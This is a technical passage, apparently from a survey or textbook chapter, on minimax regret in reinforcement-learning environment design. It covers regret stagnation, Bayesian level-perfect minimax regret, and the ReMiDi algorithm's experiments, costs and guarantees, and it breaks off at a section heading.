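None of these experiments tests regret stagnation. Since the agent sees the whole grid, v is zero. Under partial observability, a policy within ε of minimax regret has expected regret of at most v + ε on D. Subtracting the irreducible part, Irr(D), leaves the policy's shortfall from the best available policy, which gives the third theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues:

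shortfall on D ≤ ε + g, where g = v − Irr(D)

This is the bound given earlier, with ε added for approximate optimisation. With full observability, the irreducible regret gap g is zero and the second theorem's guarantee holds again. Otherwise, the loss can be as large as g.

Suppose a set of levels has returns from 0 to 1, ignoring discounting. In two of the levels, a prize is hidden behind one of two identical doors, the left door in one level and the right door in the other. The mouse gets 1 for opening the correct door and 0 for opening the wrong one. As in the T-mazes, its best worst-case strategy is to flip a coin, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each level.

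The remaining levels are mazes in which the mouse can see reachable cheese that is never in the corner. Reaching the cheese gives 0.5, and anything else gives 0. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has a regret of 0.5 in every maze. If it also chooses doors by coin flip, its largest regret over all levels is 0.5. No policy can do better, so this is an exact minimax regret policy even though it misgeneralises in every maze.

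At equilibrium, the adversary can keep to the two hidden-goal levels, so the mouse may never practise on a maze. The cost depends on how often mazes appear in deployment. Suppose that the two hidden-goal levels are equally common:

| Share of mazes in deployment | Best average return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Irreducible regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
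| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mouse's loss equals the gap in every row, so the third theorem cannot promise anything better in this example.

Domain randomisation can do better here. If 10% of its training levels are mazes and the rest are the two hidden-goal levels in equal numbers, ignoring the cheese lowers average return by 0.05. An agent within 0.01 of the best average must therefore reach the cheese at least 80% of the time.

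The guarantee also depends on which levels the designer includes. Without the two hidden-goal levels, v would be zero and every minimax regret policy would collect the cheese. Adding them removes that protection from every maze, even if the mouse never meets a pair of doors in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the standard objective and suggest that a lexicographic refinement, which minimizes the worst regret first and then smaller ones, could address it.

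The possible gain from any refinement depends on v. Irreducible regret cannot be negative, so g is never larger than v. If the prize behind the doors were worth only 0.04, v would be 0.02, and every minimax regret policy would come within 0.02 of the best available return on any deployment distribution. A designer may also be able to reduce v by letting the agent observe the missing information, for example by putting a sign on the correct door. Removing the hidden-goal levels from the set would also reduce v, but the guarantee would not hold if the agent ever met them.

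## Refining the objective level by level: Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

The mouse that ignored the visible cheese could have collected it without weakening its worst-case guarantee. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that favours such improvements, called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP). It narrows the choice among minimax regret policies in rounds. Once the adversary has settled on the levels with the highest regret, BLP fixes the agent's behaviour on those levels, removes them and starts a new game on the rest.

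### Solving the game in rounds

The definition depends on which trajectories can occur. A trajectory is realisable under a policy π and a set of levels Θ′ if an agent following π could produce it on at least one level in Θ′, and T_π(Θ′) is the set of all such trajectories. This set depends on the policy as well as the levels. For example, an agent that always turns left in T-mazes never produces a trajectory with a right turn.

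The following steps lead to a BLP policy:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game. Call the equilibrium policy π₁ and the adversary's distribution Λ₁.
2. Fix the policy on every trajectory that is realisable under π₁ and the levels in the support of Λ₁.
3. Remove those levels from the adversary's options.
4. Solve the game on the remaining levels, leaving the agent free to change its behaviour only on the other trajectories.
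5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, keeping everything fixed so far, until every level has been in some adversary's support.

Beukman and colleagues call the game in step 4 the refined minimax regret game under π and Θ′, where π is the policy from the previous round and Θ′ contains all the levels removed so far. The agent may use any policy π′ of the form

π′(a | τ) = π(a | τ) if τ is in T_π(Θ′), and any probabilities otherwise

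The adversary chooses among the levels outside Θ′, and its payoff is still the agent's regret. Each round removes at least one level, so N levels take at most N rounds.

In the T-maze game, the first adversary picks L and R half the time each, and the agent learns to flip a coin. BLP then fixes the coin flip and removes both T-mazes, so the second adversary can choose only ordinary mazes. These do not look like T-mazes, so the agent is free to learn them, and the adversary has a reason to choose any maze the agent still fails to solve. The same procedure would lead the mouse to open doors by coin flip and collect the cheese in every maze.

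Two rounds are not always enough. The third T-maze looks like the others, has its goal on the left and gives a reward of only 0.5 or −0.5. Once BLP has fixed the coin flip, regret in this maze stays at 0.5 whatever else the agent learns. The second adversary therefore chooses it whenever regret in the ordinary mazes is below 0.5, which happens once the agent solves each of them at least four times in nine. Learning then stagnates again, at a lower level of regret. The agent has an incentive to solve every ordinary maze reliably only after the third round removes this T-maze too.

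BLP fixes behaviour on trajectories rather than whole levels, so the agent's behaviour can still improve in part of a level. Suppose an ordinary maze begins with the same corridor and junction as a T-maze, but has further passages beyond. The agent must still flip a coin at the junction. After the turn, it sees something that no T-maze contains, and from there it can do whatever suits the maze. If it can walk back from a wrong turn, the mistake only delays it, but if a door shuts behind it, it fails to reach the goal half the time.

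### What each round preserves

Beukman and colleagues first prove a theorem about a single round. Let π be any policy, Θ′ any set of levels, and π′ an equilibrium policy of the refined game under π and Θ′. Then

Regret(π′, θ) = Regret(π, θ) for every θ in Θ′

max over θ outside Θ′ of Regret(π′, θ) ≤ max over θ outside Θ′ of Regret(π, θ)

The equation holds because π and π′ give the same action probabilities after every history that can occur on the levels in Θ′, so their returns there are equal. The inequality holds because the agent may choose π in the refined game, so solving the game cannot give a higher maximum regret than keeping π.

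The minimax regret refinement theorem applies this result round after round. If πᵢ is the policy from round i, then:

- πᵢ is still a minimax regret policy.
- The largest regret on levels that no earlier adversary sampled is no higher under πᵢ than under πᵢ₋₁.
- On the levels removed in any earlier round j, regret is the same under πᵢ as it was under πⱼ.

The proof is by induction. The first policy is minimax regret by definition. Each later round leaves regret unchanged on the removed levels and doesn't raise the maximum on the others, so the largest regret overall never exceeds the minimax regret value v.

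At the equilibrium of round i, every level in the adversary's support has the same regret, vᵢ, and later rounds cannot change it. A level's final regret is therefore the value of the round that removed it, and these values never increase from one round to the next. On a deployment distribution D, the agent's expected regret is the average of the levels' final regrets, weighted by how often each level appears. Subtracting Irr(D) gives the agent's shortfall from the best available policy. For plain minimax regret, the corresponding bound uses v for every level. In the mouse example, the doors have a value of 0.5 and the mazes a value of 0, so the shortfall is zero for all four deployment mixtures considered earlier.

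BLP does not always reach the lowest possible worst-case regret on the remaining levels. In the third T-maze, always turning left would remove all regret, but BLP rules this out because it has already fixed the coin flip. Beukman and colleagues guarantee only that BLP does at least as well as any other policy with the same fixed behaviour. Their proofs also assume a finite set of levels and an exact equilibrium in every round, which their learning algorithm, ReMiDi, can only approximate.

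If one policy can be optimal on every level, BLP has nothing to add, since v is already zero.

### A worked example with six levels

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a second version of their six-level game, in which the agent sees one observation and chooses action A or B. Instead of having one observation each, the levels now share three observations in pairs. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of choosing A after the first, second and third observation:

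| Level | Observation | Reward, A | Reward, B | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2p |
| 2 | First | 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4(1 − p) |
| 3 | Second | −0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4q |
| 4 | Second | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2(1 − q) |
| 5 | Third | −1 | 1 | 2r |
| 6 | Third | 1 | −1 | 2(1 − r) |

Levels 5 and 6 work like T-mazes L and R: the best the agent can do is set r = 1/2, which leaves a regret of 1 on both, and the equilibrium adversary picks each of them half the time. (The paper's discussion of the results counts levels from zero, so it calls them levels 4 and 5.)

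On the other levels, a minimax regret policy only has to keep regret at or below 1. Level 1 always meets this condition, and level 2 meets it when 1.4(1 − p) ≤ 1, so the policy can choose A after the first observation with any probability p ≥ 2/7. At p = 2/7, the agent's average return on level 2 is −0.3, while always choosing A would give 0.7.

In the refined game, levels 5 and 6 are gone and the agent's behaviour after the third observation cannot change. Raising p increases regret on level 1 and reduces it on level 2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

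0.2p = 1.4(1 − p), which gives p = 7/8

Both regrets are then 0.175. Levels 3 and 4 are the mirror image, so q = 1/8 and their regrets are also 0.175. The largest regret on the four levels is therefore 0.175, whereas it could be as high as 1 under plain minimax regret.

The refinement can increase regret on some levels. For an agent with p = 2/7, it raises regret on level 1 from about 0.06 to 0.175 in order to reduce the much larger regret on level 2. The theorem guarantees only that the maximum regret will not rise.

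The second adversary may sample all four levels or only one pair. If it samples only levels 1 and 2, at a ratio of seven to one, BLP needs a third round to cover levels 3 and 4. The policy is the same either way, because p = 7/8 and q = 1/8 are the only values that keep regret at or below 0.175 on all four levels.

### Perfect Bayesian behaviour

Game theorists have long known of a problem similar to regret stagnation. Even in a Nash equilibrium, a player may have a poor plan for situations that never arise while both players follow their strategies, such as ordinary mazes in the T-maze game. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a stricter standard that also covers these situations. It requires each player to act optimally at every point, given some belief about the situation, and to update that belief by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply after an event the player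 gave zero probability, because it would require dividing by zero, so the player may then adopt a new belief.

An agent in environment design is uncertain about which level it is in. After a trajectory τ, it could be in any level that can produce τ. After every trajectory, a perfect Bayesian policy acts optimally given some probability distribution over those levels, and each distribution follows from the previous one by Bayes' rule whenever possible. Beukman and colleagues prove that a BLP policy acts like some perfect Bayesian policy on every trajectory that the BLP policy can produce on any level.

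The proof identifies a suitable belief for each trajectory:

- If the trajectory can occur in the first round, the belief is Λ₁ updated on what the agent has seen. If other behaviour from that point on gave a higher expected return under this belief, the agent could switch to it and lower its expected regret against Λ₁, so the first round would not be at equilibrium.
- If the trajectory first occurs in round i, the belief comes from Λᵢ in the same way. The agent's behaviour after that trajectory was still free in round i, so the argument carries over.
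- If the policy never produces the trajectory in any round, behaviour after it has no effect on regret. The proof can replace that behaviour with actions that are optimal under some belief. This is why the theorem covers only trajectories that the policy can produce.

In a T-maze, the agent behaves as if L and R were equally likely. When it sees an ordinary maze, to which Λ₁ assigned zero probability, it behaves as if the level came from a later adversary's distribution.

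These beliefs are consistent but may be far from the truth. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, prove a similar result for statistics. After seeing the data, a minimax regret rule chooses the action that is best under an updated "least favourable prior", the statistical counterpart of the equilibrium adversary's distribution. Lim and Park then ask whether anyone could reasonably hold the updated belief.

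One of Lim and Park's examples, taken from earlier work by the economist Jörg Stoye, is a medical trial in which coin flips decide who gets which treatment. Of 1,000 patients on the old treatment, 550 recover, and of 100 on the new one, 99 do. Stoye's minimax regret rule selects the treatment whose number of recoveries exceeds half its number of patients by more. The excess is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one, so the rule selects the old treatment. Lim and Park show that every least favourable prior puts all its weight on cases where the two recovery rates differ by about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.02.

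The example is extreme, since coin flips would almost never produce such uneven groups. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 patients and found that the rule sometimes rejects a treatment that a standard significance test supports, especially when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1.

BLP can have the same weakness. Suppose almost every T-maze in deployment is the third kind, with its goal on the left. The agent will still choose left or right with equal probability, because the belief behind its choice assigns that maze zero probability.

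### Why BLP does not start afresh after every observation

A simpler refinement would require the agent to satisfy minimax regret after every trajectory, over all levels that are still possible. Beukman and colleagues consider two versions of this idea and reject both.

One version keeps the usual definition of regret, which covers the whole episode. For each trajectory, the policy must have the smallest possible maximum regret over the levels that could have produced it. Such a policy may not exist. Suppose two levels have the same first observation but different second observations, and require different first actions. After the second observation, only one level is possible, so the policy must be optimal on that level, including in its first action. No policy can meet this requirement on both levels, because the first action comes before the observations differ.

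The other version measures regret only from the current point onwards. Such a policy always exists, but it can lose the original guarantee. Suppose the agent is in either a red level or a blue level and receives a signal that names the correct colour 99% of the time. It must then bet $100 on the colour. The best policy for the red level always bets on red and wins $100. The possible policies compare as follows:

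| Policy | Average gain, red | Average gain, blue | Regret, red | Regret, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on red | 100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| Follow the signal | 98 | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| Bet against the signal | −98 | −98 | 198 | 198 |
| Always bet on blue | −100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Following the signal has a maximum regret of 2, and no policy can do better. If the agent sees a red signal and then applies minimax regret again, both levels are still possible, and the rule ignores how likely each one is. A wrong bet has a regret of 200 on either level, so flipping a coin minimizes the maximum regret. The same is true after a blue signal. An agent that always flips a coin breaks even on average, and its regret on both levels is 100 instead of 2.

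The two answers differ because the original calculation averages over signals. An agent that follows the signal loses only 1% of the time on each level. But once the signal has arrived, the worst case is that it was wrong.

Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best at the start is no longer best, by the same rule, at a later point. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, identifies two causes, the arrival of information and the loss of options. In one of his examples, an investor can sell a stock immediately, for a gain of zero, or wait. If the price first falls by 7, the investor can sell at that loss or keep holding, which leads to a total gain of 4 or a total loss of 16. The minimax regret plan at the start is to wait but to sell if the price falls. Selling after the fall has a regret of at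 most 11, while holding has a regret of 16 if the price falls again, because the investor could have sold for zero at the start. Once the price has fallen, selling for zero is no longer an option, so the largest regret from holding is 9, less than the 11 from selling, and the investor holds.

Hayashi proves that no rule whose choices depend on the available options can be fully consistent if the decision maker considers only what is still possible. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, examine what happens when forgone options stay in the comparison. The investor would then sell as planned. They prove that keeping these options prevents reversals if no new information arrives. When information arrives, keeping them is necessary but not sufficient.

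Regret in environment design already includes forgone options, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start of the level. That does not help with the bet, where the agent makes no choices before the signal. It therefore loses no options, and the reversal comes entirely from the information.

Halpern and Leung also give conditions on beliefs that restore consistency. Roughly, it must be possible to combine any belief about which information will arrive with any belief about what is true once it has arrived. In the bet, this would mean letting the adversary choose the level again after the signal. The agent would then learn nothing from the signal, so flipping a coin would be the best plan from the start. This plan would be consistent but would lose the original guarantee.

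Lim and Park propose another solution, which minimises the average of the worst regret after each observation, weighted by a probability distribution over the observations. The decision maker has to supply that distribution and a set of beliefs to consider after each observation. If each set includes every possible belief, the agent in the bet again flips a coin.

For a person, dynamic inconsistency can mean abandoning a plan. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes a diner with an unidentified food allergy whose lowest-regret plan is to order plain rice at a Chinese restaurant. Once there, the diner no longer compares rice with the Italian alternatives and orders a stir-fry. A diner who foresees this goes to the Italian restaurant. A trained agent doesn't have this problem, because its policy already specifies what to do after every trajectory.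 For environment design, the inconsistency matters mainly because it limits what a refinement can require.

BLP stays within this limit by never changing behaviour on trajectories that earlier rounds could produce. In the bet, any equilibrium adversary gives each level a probability of at least 1%, since otherwise the agent would do better by ignoring the signal. So both levels are in the first adversary's support, and BLP keeps the policy of following the signal.

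### What noise does to the refinement

BLP fixes behaviour on every trajectory that the earlier levels could produce, no matter how unlikely. With noisy observations, this could fix almost everything the agent does. Beukman and colleagues do not analyse such a case, so the following calculation is an inference from their definitions.

Suppose each level in the six-level game shows its own observation 98% of the time and each of the other two observations 1% of the time. Levels 5 and 6 still force a regret of 1, and the first adversary still chooses only those two. But these levels can now produce all three observations, so the first round fixes the agent's behaviour after every observation and leaves it no choices in the refined game.

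The result then depends on which minimax regret policy the first round happens to reach. Two possibilities are:

| Policy | A after first observation | A after second | A after third | Regret on 5 and 6 | Largest regret on 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 28% | 72% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 89% | 11% | 50% | 1 | 0.175 |

Both are minimax regret policies, and BLP accepts whichever comes first. Without noise, BLP would have guaranteed regret of at most 0.175 on levels 1 to 4. Reducing the noise to one observation in a million would not restore that guarantee, because the definition depends only on whether a trajectory is possible. The refinement theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that regret will not rise.

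The same thing happens whenever every level can produce every observation history, whatever the agent does. The agent's behaviour is then free to change only after actions it never takes, and such changes cannot affect regret.

Decision theorists have found a similar problem. Lim and Park point out that if a decision maker considers every possible prior, and the data could have come from any state, updating each prior leaves the full set of priors unchanged. Halpern and Leung give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 25% and 75%. If the observer updates each possibility separately, they learn nothing about the coin, even after 100 flips.

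Beukman and colleagues suggest two ways to extend their method to random environments. One is to include the random seed in the level. In the noisy six-level game, the adversary could then choose versions of levels 5 and 6 that show the first observation. The agent would have to flip a coin after that observation to keep its regret on those two levels at 1, and by the same argument it would have to flip one after the second observation too. Its largest regret on levels 1 to 4 would be 0.7, which is better than 1 but four times the value without noise. Making the noise rarer would not help, since the adversary could still choose it.

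They also suggest learning how likely each trajectory is on earlier levels, and treating it as distinguishable if its probability is below a threshold. This works well in the six-level game because the first and second observations together appear only 2% of the time on levels 5 and 6, so new behaviour after them could raise regret there by at most 0.04.

A threshold for whole trajectories is harder to set in long episodes. If an agent makes 100 observations and each has a 10% chance of error, even the error-free trajectory has a probability of about one in 38,000. A fixed threshold could therefore treat nearly every trajectory as new, including ordinary ones from the earlier levels. Comparing a trajectory's probability on the earlier levels with its probability on the remaining ones would avoid this. Halpern and Leung use a similar idea when they weight each probability distribution by how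 well it predicted the evidence. The original guarantee would then hold only approximately, because regret on an earlier level could rise by up to the chance of meeting a newly freed trajectory there, multiplied by the range of possible returns.

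## The ReMiDi algorithm: experiments and practical cost

Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) as a proof-of-concept algorithm for learning a BLP policy. In theory, it solves a sequence of minimax regret games and keeps a separate policy from each. The version they tested takes several shortcuts, so only part of the theory applies to the agents they trained.

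### The algorithm on paper

ReMiDi has an outer loop, which starts a new game on each pass, and an inner loop, which trains a new policy πᵢ against a new adversary Λᵢ. The inner loop works as follows:

1. Draw a level from Λᵢ.
2. Run the agent in that level with a policy that combines πᵢ with the policies from earlier rounds.
3. Check whether the earlier adversaries' levels could have produced the same trajectory. If they could, discard it. Otherwise, use it to update πᵢ and Λᵢ.
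4. Repeat until πᵢ and Λᵢ reach a Nash equilibrium.

The outer loop ends once every level has been in some adversary's support.

Under the combined policy, the agent follows π₁ whenever the first adversary's levels could have produced its trajectory so far. Otherwise, it follows π₂ if the second adversary's levels could have produced it, and so on. In the T-maze game, π₁ flips the coin at the junction and π₂ handles ordinary mazes. Training π₂ cannot change the coin flip, because the agent never uses π₂ in a T-maze.

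This procedure works with any regret-based adversary. With PAIRED, for example, each round would need a new level builder, but all rounds could use the same antagonist.

### The version in the experiments

Beukman and colleagues built their working version of ReMiDi on robust PLR, so each adversary is a buffer of high-regret levels. Training begins as ordinary robust PLR. After a fixed number of iterations, ReMiDi sets the first buffer aside and starts an empty one with an extra admission test. As the agent acts in a new level, the program takes the same actions in every level from the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the new level's observations match those of any one stored level throughout, ReMiDi rejects it. Otherwise, ReMiDi uses the new level's regret score to decide whether to admit it, as in robust PLR.

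The test does not check whether the agent's earlier policy would have taken the same actions. This should make little difference, because policies of this kind normally give every action a nonzero probability.

A single neural network replaces the separate policies and trains only on the parts of a trajectory that differ from all earlier levels. If a maze begins with the same corridor as a stored T-maze, the network doesn't train on the steps in the corridor. It starts training at the first observation that no stored level would have produced.

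Rejecting levels with complete overlap can also save a round. BLP needs an extra round to remove the T-maze with the smaller reward, but ReMiDi would reject it immediately because it looks the same as the stored levels. This does not hurt the agent, because its behaviour in that maze can no longer change.

The settings differed between experiments:

| | Mazes | Levers | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
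| Updates in total | 30,000 | 2,500 | 200 |
| Levels in robust PLR's buffer | 4,000 | 64 | 512 |
| ReMiDi's buffers | 4 of 256 levels | 2 of 32 levels | 2 of 512 levels |
| Training iterations before the next buffer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 |

ReMiDi keeps the last buffer until training ends. In the maze experiments, the last buffer therefore accounts for close to nine-tenths of training.

Beukman and colleagues tuned robust PLR on ordinary mazes and reused those settings, apart from the buffers, for ReMiDi in the maze experiments. ReMiDi performed better with buffers of 256 levels than with buffers of 1,000. The comparison is therefore not perfectly matched, but buffer size is unlikely to explain the large differences in which levels each method selected.

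### The tabular game

The simplest test uses the six-level game. The adversary learns a probability for each level, and the agent learns separate action probabilities for each observation. They take turns making five updates each. Beukman and colleagues ran this experiment with 50 random seeds and their other experiments with 10.

When pairs of levels shared an observation, ordinary regret-based training quickly reached the minimax regret value. The adversary then sampled only the two levels with the highest irreducible regret, and the agent did not reach its best possible performance on the other four. ReMiDi began the same way, then removed those two levels, moved the adversary's probability to the other four, and reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret on them.

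This experiment comes closest to the theoretical algorithm. A single observation shows whether a level overlaps with earlier ones, and the agent stores its behaviour after each observation separately. Unlike with a neural network, learning what to do after one observation therefore cannot change what the agent does after another.

### T-mazes and blindfolds

In the first maze experiment, the generator produced a T-maze half the time and an ordinary maze with 25 randomly placed walls the other half. A T-maze episode ended as soon as the agent moved. The generator varied the T-mazes' boundaries at random, which made each stored T-maze unique without changing the task. In ordinary mazes, a program calculated exact regret by finding the shortest path to the goal and subtracting the agent's average return from the return for taking that path.

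Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a standard set of test mazes that no agent had seen in training. ReMiDi also began with T-mazes, but rejected them once it started its second buffer. It solved more of the test mazes than robust PLR or a version of robust PLR that selected levels with low returns instead of high regret.

The second experiment used only ordinary mazes, but the generator blindfolded the agent in half of them. Robust PLR's buffer filled almost entirely with blindfolded mazes. ReMiDi again did better on the test mazes, where the agent could see, but robust PLR still solved many of them. Beukman and colleagues connect this result to research by Wijmans and colleagues (2023) on maps that emerge in the memories of blind navigation agents.

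The two experiments suggest that the harm from stagnation depends on what the agent can learn from the levels that remain. A T-maze ends after one move, so the agent learns nothing from it about navigating mazes. A blindfolded agent still has to move around walls and reach a goal, and some of that skill seems to carry over when it can see.

### Hidden levers

In the game with 64 levers, the generator made the correct answer visible to the agent in half the levels. Beukman and colleagues set a higher reward for levels with hidden answers, to represent a harder problem that is worth more to solve. With the answer hidden, robust PLR and ReMiDi both succeeded about once in 64 attempts, as expected from guessing. With the answer visible, ReMiDi succeeded every time, while robust PLR failed because it had hardly trained on those levels.

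Beukman and colleagues conclude from these results that both agents satisfy minimax regret. The success rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because an average success rate cannot distinguish random guessing from always pulling the first lever. If each answer were equally likely, both policies would succeed once in 64 times on average. But always pulling the first lever has a largest regret of 20, because the agent would lose 10 on levels where it could have won 10. Random guessing has a slightly lower largest regret, of about 19.7.

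The gain on visible levers is clear evidence that ReMiDi improves performance outside the highest-regret levels. But this is an easy case for ReMiDi, because a single observation shows whether the answer is hidden, and all hidden-answer levels look identical.

### Walking robots

The last experiment used four simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator, with episodes of up to 100 steps. In type A levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its movements by multiplying each part of its action by a different number. In type B levels, it had to guess whether one part of its action should be positive or negative. The reward was 10,000 for a correct guess and -10,000 for a wrong one, and the episode then ended. The robot's observations included the type of level.

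The table gives average returns, with standard deviations, for walking without any distortion after training:

| Robot | Robust PLR | Lowest-return adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 ± 2 | −49 ± 4 | 257 ± 35 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 ± 14 | −16 ± 3 | 321 ± 16 |
| Hopper | 67 ± 19 | 86 ± 15 | 193 ± 2 |
| Walker | 126 ± 68 | 148 ± 67 | 344 ± 21 |

ReMiDi had the highest average return on every robot. The other two methods trained mainly on type B levels, where an agent could learn nothing useful beyond guessing.

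The size of the rewards made this outcome almost certain. A robot that guesses at random has an average return of zero in type B levels, so its regret is 10,000. In the walking test, no method averaged more than 344. An adversary that compares the two types by regret will therefore tend not to choose a walking level, even when the robot can barely walk. The experiment shows that ReMiDi can escape an extreme case of stagnation, but it doesn't show how often such cases arise in robotics.

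Regret was also less exact here than in the mazes. No formula gives the best return for a walking robot, so Beukman and colleagues benchmarked every type A level against the return of a policy trained without distortions. They reasoned that a policy designed for one level could correct for its distortion. This reasoning may fail if the level weakens a movement so much that the robot cannot compensate within its physical limits.

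### What the comparisons leave out

Beukman and colleagues say they designed these tasks to have irreducible regret. They add that the resulting stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One explanation is that a single policy can often do well on every level. They also argue that irreducible regret causes less trouble when methods use imperfect estimates of regret, as most do.

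However, imperfect estimates do not always help. MaxMC scores a level by the agent's highest past return there minus its predicted return. In a T-maze, an agent that guesses at random predicts a return of 0, and after one correct guess its highest return is 1, so the score is 1, the same as the true regret. An ordinary maze that the agent has never solved gets a score of about 0. Robust PLR with MaxMC should therefore favour T-mazes even more strongly than it does with exact regret.

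Even once ReMiDi had excluded the T-mazes, MaxMC could still leave unsolved mazes out of the next buffer. The experiments avoid this problem by giving ReMiDi exact scores or, for robots, the benchmark described above. *No Regrets* (2024) describes exact regret as intractable in complex settings, so how well ReMiDi works with estimated regret is an important open question for its practical use.

The experiments with neural networks also lack a comparison with domain randomisation. In the maze, blindfold and lever tasks, the agent could learn something useful on half the generated levels. An agent trained directly on the generator's output would have kept practising on those levels, so it might have matched ReMiDi on the reported tests. Monette and colleagues note that domain randomisation can compete with other methods in simple environments but falls behind in more complex ones.

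ReMiDi has a theoretical advantage over domain randomisation in the T-mazes. If the goal is equally likely to be left or right, every way of choosing a direction has the same average return, so domain randomisation gives the agent no incentive to choose each direction with equal probability. Regret-based training does, because an adversary can exploit an agent that favours one side. But the maze tests measure success only in ordinary mazes, so they do not show whether ReMiDi's agents still chose both directions equally often at the end of training.

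### The cost of more games and more simulation

In theory, ReMiDi may need as many games as there are levels. The maze example in JaxUED, the software library on which ReMiDi is built, uses a 13-by-13 grid, and there are more than 10²⁹ ways to place 25 walls on it. The experiments, however, stopped at four games for mazes and two for levers and robots.

A few games are enough when all the levels with irreducible regret look alike, as the T-mazes did. Suppose each T-maze had one of 10,000 visible wall patterns, none of which indicated where the goal was. A T-maze with a new pattern would pass the overlap test and enter the next buffer with a regret of about 1. Four buffers of 256 levels hold only 1,024 levels, so T-mazes could fill all of them, and the agent might never practise on ordinary mazes. Removing these T-mazes would take many more games, much larger buffers or a test that ignored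 irrelevant differences.

Detecting overlap also takes a lot of simulation. ReMiDi compares each new trajectory only with levels stored in earlier buffers. With four buffers of 256 levels, that means 256 levels in the second round, 512 in the third and 768 in the fourth.

The maze experiments ran 32 environments in parallel for 256 steps at a time, or 8,192 agent steps per batch. Taking each of those actions in 768 stored levels adds up to

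8,192 × 768 = 6,291,456 simulator steps

for one batch in the last round. This is the maximum if the program compares every step, and it could do less by dropping a stored level as soon as its observations differ. The program also needs to know which parts of a trajectory to exclude when the agent trains on a level from the current buffer. Since the agent's actions may have changed since its last visit, this can require another comparison.

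The neural network does not choose actions in the extra steps or learn from them, and a graphics processor can run many simple mazes at once. The same number of steps would take much longer in a slow physics simulator. Beukman and colleagues do not report running times, so the actual increase in running time is unknown.

The comparison also relies on deterministic environments, in which the same actions always produce the same observations in a given level. If chance affects what happens, a stored level could have produced the trajectory even when the observations don't match. Including the random seed in the level makes the comparison possible again, but creates many more levels. Beukman and colleagues also suggest learning a model of how likely each trajectory is. This would avoid replaying every action in every stored level, but errors in the model could lead ReMiDi to change behaviour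 it should preserve or to withhold training the agent still needs.

### Stopping each game on schedule

In theory, ReMiDi starts a new game only after the previous one has reached equilibrium, but Beukman and colleagues note that this is difficult to detect. They suggest waiting for expected regret to level off. A plateau would not prove equilibrium, since learning can slow for other reasons. In their experiments, they instead gave each adversary a fixed amount of training.

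Starting the next round too late wastes training on levels the agent can learn nothing more from, but starting it too early can be worse, because ReMiDi then treats behaviour the agent hasn't finished learning as final. For example, if a lever level with a visible answer is still in the first buffer when the second round starts, every later copy of that level produces the same observation. ReMiDi therefore rejects those copies, and the agent gets no more direct training on that answer. This was unlikely in the published experiment, because hidden-answer levels had far higher regret and filled the first buffer.

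A buffer is also an imperfect substitute for an adversary's support. It holds a limited number of levels, and robust PLR may have replaced some that the equilibrium adversary would still sample. ReMiDi compares new levels only with those in the buffer when the round ends. In the main experiments, one stored level could represent many others that looked the same, but this may not be true in more varied environments.

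### Forgetting earlier behaviour

ReMiDi has no mechanism to prevent the shared network from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds. It excludes old trajectories from later updates, but the same weights determine the agent's behavior on all trajectories, so training on an ordinary maze can change what the agent does in a T-maze.

Suppose later training shifts the agent's probability of turning left in a T-maze from 50% to 90%. Its regret when the goal is on the right rises from 1 to 1.8, so its policy is no longer minimax regret. Ordinary robust PLR could correct this, because T-mazes with the goal on the right would now have the highest scores. ReMiDi rejects those T-mazes, so nothing in its later rounds moves the probability back towards 50%.

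Beukman and colleagues suggest returning periodically to the earlier buffers, or training on new levels with the constraint that performance on old ones must not fall, but they used neither method in their experiments. Occasional practice on old levels would reduce forgetting but might not prevent it, and the constraint would require reliable measurements of performance on the stored levels.

Keeping the policies separate, as the algorithm does in theory, would prevent forgetting entirely. But the agent would have to determine which policy to use each time it acted, even after training. With the overlap test from the maze experiments, this could require simulating up to 768 stored levels alongside the real one. The shared network avoids this step and lets skills learned in one round help in the next.

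### Which guarantees survive

Ending the outer loop early weakens the theoretical guarantees the least. The refinement theorem applies after every round, so it still holds for an agent that stops after four exact rounds. But unless those rounds cover every level, the policy may not be BLP, and the result about perfect Bayesian behaviour no longer applies to everything the agent might encounter.

Inexact games weaken the guarantee gradually, as long as later rounds leave the earlier behaviour unchanged. Let ε₁ be the amount by which the first policy's largest regret exceeds the minimax value v. For each later round i, let εᵢ be the amount by which the policy's largest regret on the remaining levels exceeds the lowest value possible in that round. After k rounds,

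largest regret ≤ v + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

This follows because regret on the removed levels stays the same, while the largest regret on the remaining levels rises by at most εᵢ in round i. With a fixed training budget, these errors are unknown, so the formula does not give a usable bound for the trained agents.

Even this weaker bound is not guaranteed with a shared network, because the theorem requires behaviour on the earlier trajectories to stay exactly the same, and ReMiDi preserves it only approximately. The neural-network results are evidence that the method can restore learning on neglected levels, but there is no proof that those agents kept their original worst-case protection. Measuring their largest regret on the earlier buffers at the end of training would test this more directly.

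### Code and later use

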